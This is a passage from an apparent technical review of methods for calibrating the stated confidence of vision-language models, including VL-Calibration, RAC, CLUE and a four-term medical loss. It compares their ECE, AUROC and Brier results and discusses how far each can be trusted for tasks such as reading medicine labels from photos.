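After VL-Calibration, hiding the reasoning slightly raised average confidence, although the 95% interval for the 4B model (−0.037 to 0.013) includes zero. A planted error lowered confidence by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and errors in the visual description had the least effect. On GQA, the 8B model's paired score fell from 0.145 to 0.011.

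The self-reading score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that reads its reasoning perfectly can still score zero. Suppose a model gives one right and one wrong answer. With its reasoning visible, it states a confidence of 0.9 for the right answer and 0.1 for the wrong one. With the reasoning hidden, it states 0.5 for both. The average confidence is 0.5 in both conditions, so the score is zero, even though the model ranked the answers perfectly when it could see its reasoning. Any model that is calibrated in both conditions scores zero. Comparing AUROC with and without the reasoning would avoid this.

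The paired test is better, but two of its three comparisons are hard to interpret. When the planted error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer stays correct, so a confidence score that estimates whether the answer is right doesn't have to fall much. The errors are also subtle. An 8B judge model that could see the images identified the flawed version in only about 72% to 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

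The criticism does hold for VL-Calibration's visual confidence, though. That score is supposed to express confidence in the visual description, so a false observation should lower it noticeably.

Yang and colleagues support their case with three further experiments:

- **Rewording.** Replacing the visual description barely changed the confidence in 82% to 90% of comparisons for the trained 4B model, up from about 40% before training. But the instructions for writing the replacements required them to fit the image and keep the same answer, so a stable confidence is often appropriate.
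- **Partial hiding.** Confidence fell modestly as the researchers hid up to 75% of the reasoning, then rose when they hid all of it.
- **Self-correction.** When the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence showed no systematic drop over the next sentence. A drop isn't always right here either, since rechecking can fix a mistake.

However, when Xiao and colleagues removed the images from one benchmark, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the untrained model's fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. The trained model's confidence therefore responds strongly to whether there is an image, even if it responds weakly to mistakes in what the model writes about the image.

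### Whether users need more than correct frequencies

A pharmacist can use a model's stated confidence to decide which readings to check, even if that confidence doesn't follow from the model's written reasoning. It only needs to be well calibrated and rank answers well. Token probabilities and calibration maps don't follow from the written reasoning either.

The property matters more when the questions change or when someone acts on the reason for the doubt. A model that has learned that its geometry answers are usually right has no basis for judging its answers about medicine labels. The MM-Vet and GQA results are what we would expect from such a model, though they don't prove that this is the cause. Low visual confidence from VL-Calibration could signal that a user should take another photo, but only if that confidence falls when the model misreads the current one.

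The most direct check is therefore to measure calibration and AUROC separately for each type of question the system will face. A test with changed images could add to this. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) replace the image with another real one and measure whether confidence falls when the model's answer goes from correct to incorrect. This avoids the problem that a planted error can leave the answer correct. Their method for medical images, DualRead, trains confidence separately from answering. They argue that joint training may interfere with learning the answers and push confidence towards 0 or 1.

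### Ranking answers to the same question

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, set a relative target instead of a numerical one. Their method, RAC, compares right and wrong answers that the model sampled for the same question, with a penalty of

max(0, 0.05 − (confidence in right answer − confidence in wrong answer)).

The penalty is 0.15 if the model gives the right answer a confidence of 0.80 and the wrong one 0.90, and zero if those values are swapped. A second penalty applies when confidence on a damaged copy of the image isn't far enough below confidence on the clean one, and the required gap can grow with the damage.

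Cui and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions from three datasets and tested on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using both clean images and images damaged to five levels of severity. The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the highest Brier score possible for a constant forecast equal to RAC's accuracy on each test set.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RAC | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RAC | Brier, RAC | Brier, constant |
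|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 0.438 | 0.544 | 0.359 | 0.311 | 0.316 | 0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.514 | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.294 | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.626 | 0.634 | 0.330 | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.232 |

RAC improves on ordinary training, but its confidences still have a worse Brier score than a constant confidence for every answer. One reason is that the ranking penalty doesn't control how high the confidences are, so 0.95 for a right answer and 0.90 for a wrong one incur no penalty. Used alone, the ranking penalty slightly raised ECE for both Qwen models. The reduction in ECE came from the damaged-image penalty.

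That second penalty ignores correctness, so it can penalize the model for being more confident in a right answer to a slightly blurred photo than in a wrong answer to the clean one. Training with heavy damage also made calibration worse. The paper doesn't report AUROC, the natural measure for a ranking method, so the size of any improvement in ranking is unknown. A calibration map is worth fitting after this kind of training because it would probably reduce the remaining ECE.

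### Learning from a teacher's averaged judgements

*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) introduces CLUE, which estimates the probability that a claim is true according to a video, a sound recording or a text. For each training claim about a video or sound recording, a larger teacher model estimates this probability five times, and the average becomes the training target. If the teacher's estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the target is 0.70.

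The smaller model has 100 special confidence tokens, each standing for a narrow range of probabilities. Training fits its distribution over these tokens to a narrow bell curve around the target. The final estimate is the average of the 100 values, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token, so it can fall between those values.

To test the method, people gave probabilities for 2,526 pairs of videos and claims. Using only the visuals, the 3-billion-parameter CLUE model had a mean squared error of 0.078 against the human judgements, compared with 0.101 for a version of CLUE that writes its probability as ordinary text and 0.105 for Qwen3-VL-32B without further training. But Qwen3-VL-32B was more accurate than CLUE at saying whether a claim was true (81.1% against 74.6%). On sound alone, the version of CLUE that writes its probability as text had a lower error than the main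 version.

The training target is the teacher's judgement, so the student can inherit the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misreads the box as "60 mg" all five times, CLUE learns to assign that reading high confidence. The paper also reports two figures for the teacher's quality that seem hard to reconcile. The averaged judgements have a mean squared error of 0.0000156, which implies a typical error of 0.4 percentage points, but their yes-or-no accuracy is only 86%. The mean squared error may have been calculated on averages instead of individual claims.

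CLUE judges claims that someone supplies, not its own answers, and the tests cover only ten news topics. It might be suitable for checking long descriptions one claim at a time, such as "A spoon lies beside the glass", but this needs testing on photos.

### A medical loss with four terms

*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence without reinforcement learning. The training data consists of four versions of each of 4,000 multiple-choice questions about medical images. The image is either the original or completely black, and the answer options are either the original list or a shuffled list with new wrong options. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of correct answers is the target *a* for its stated confidence. This requires 160,000 sampled answers, but it gives a finer target than marking a single answer right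 or wrong.

The loss has four terms:

- **Brier term.** The squared distance between the confidence c and the target a.
- **Anchor.** The squared distance between c and 0.5, which discourages extreme confidences.
- **Alignment.** The squared difference between the change in confidence and the change in accuracy from one version to another. If blacking out the image cuts accuracy from 0.9 to 0.3, confidence should also fall by 0.6.
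- **KL term.** A penalty for changing the model's predictions for the reasoning and the answer.

The first two terms have weights λ and 1 − λ. Together, they favour

c = λa + (1 − λ) × 0.5,

which equals the true chance only when a is 0.5. For the model MedGemma-4B, the researchers chose λ = 0.2. If the model always gets a question right in all four versions, the loss then favours a confidence of 0.6, and if it always gets it wrong, 0.4. The alignment term restores differences between versions of a question but not the overall level. The anchor therefore gives up the Brier score's main property in exchange for protection against overconfidence.

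The results fit this. OmniMedVQA supplied the training questions, and the other two datasets were new to the models.

| Model and test | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, OmniMedVQA | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| MedGemma-4B, PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedGemma-4B, MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
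| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniMedVQA | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.567 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, PMC-VQA | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.517 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MedXpertQA | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.487 |

MedGemma became excellent at ranking its OmniMedVQA answers by confidence, with an AUROC of 0.926. Its ECE got worse, but a calibration map could repair that. The steep drop in AUROC on the new datasets is a bigger problem. Part of the 0.926 may come from the model recognizing question types in the familiar dataset. On MedXpertQA, which requires multi-step clinical reasoning, every method tested ranked answers no better than chance.

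Both the alignment term and the KL term seem worth keeping. Removing the alignment term cut MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA by about a fifth. Removing the KL term cut MedGemma's accuracy on PMC-VQA by 15 percentage points and left about 22% of Qwen2-VL's outputs with confidence in the wrong format.

The black images are the most promising part for the tablet photo, because this loss directly trains the model to lower its confidence when the image no longer helps it answer. Nobody has yet tested the loss on real dark photos or open-ended answers, though Senoglu and colleagues list open-ended answers as future work.

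### Choosing between a stated confidence and a token-level loss

The table compares UA-CLM with VL-Calibration, the most fully tested of the methods for stated confidence.

| | UA-CLM | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| What the service must return | Token probabilities | Text only |
| What training needs | Reference answers | A way to mark sampled answers right or wrong |
| Published training run | About 1,000 questions, three passes | 12,000 questions, 15 passes, eight answers each time |
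| What the score covers | Each token | The visual description, the reasoning and the whole answer |
| AUROC on free-form image answers | 0.600 to 0.664 on OK-VQA | 0.627 to 0.707 on MM-Vet |

The AUROCs come from different models and questions, so they don't show which method ranks better. Neither is high enough to rely on without further checks.

VL-Calibration's schedule amounts to about 1.4 million sampled answers and took roughly 240 hours of H200 GPU time for the 4B model. Senoglu and colleagues' supervised training took about an hour per pass on a single GPU, after the answers had been sampled, so trying stated confidence this way takes much less compute.

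Any Brier target is harder to use with open-ended answers, because a judge has to decide which answers are right. The model then learns the chance that the judge will accept its answer. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, Brier training rewards a stated confidence of 0.74, not 0.80. A judge biased against long answers would teach the model to state lower confidence in them. UA-CLM doesn't need a judge during training, but it treats every departure from the reference wording as an error.

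If the system only has to rank answers or withhold doubtful ones, and token probabilities are available, it makes sense to start with an untrained token score and a calibration map. UA-CLM is worth trying if that score ranks answers poorly, or if the system needs to mark doubtful words. Training a stated confidence makes more sense when people will read the number, the service returns only text, and the answers are short enough to check reliably, as a reading such as "50 mg" is. For a long description, one stated confidence has the same problem as any other whole-answer score, so the model should state a confidence for each claim.
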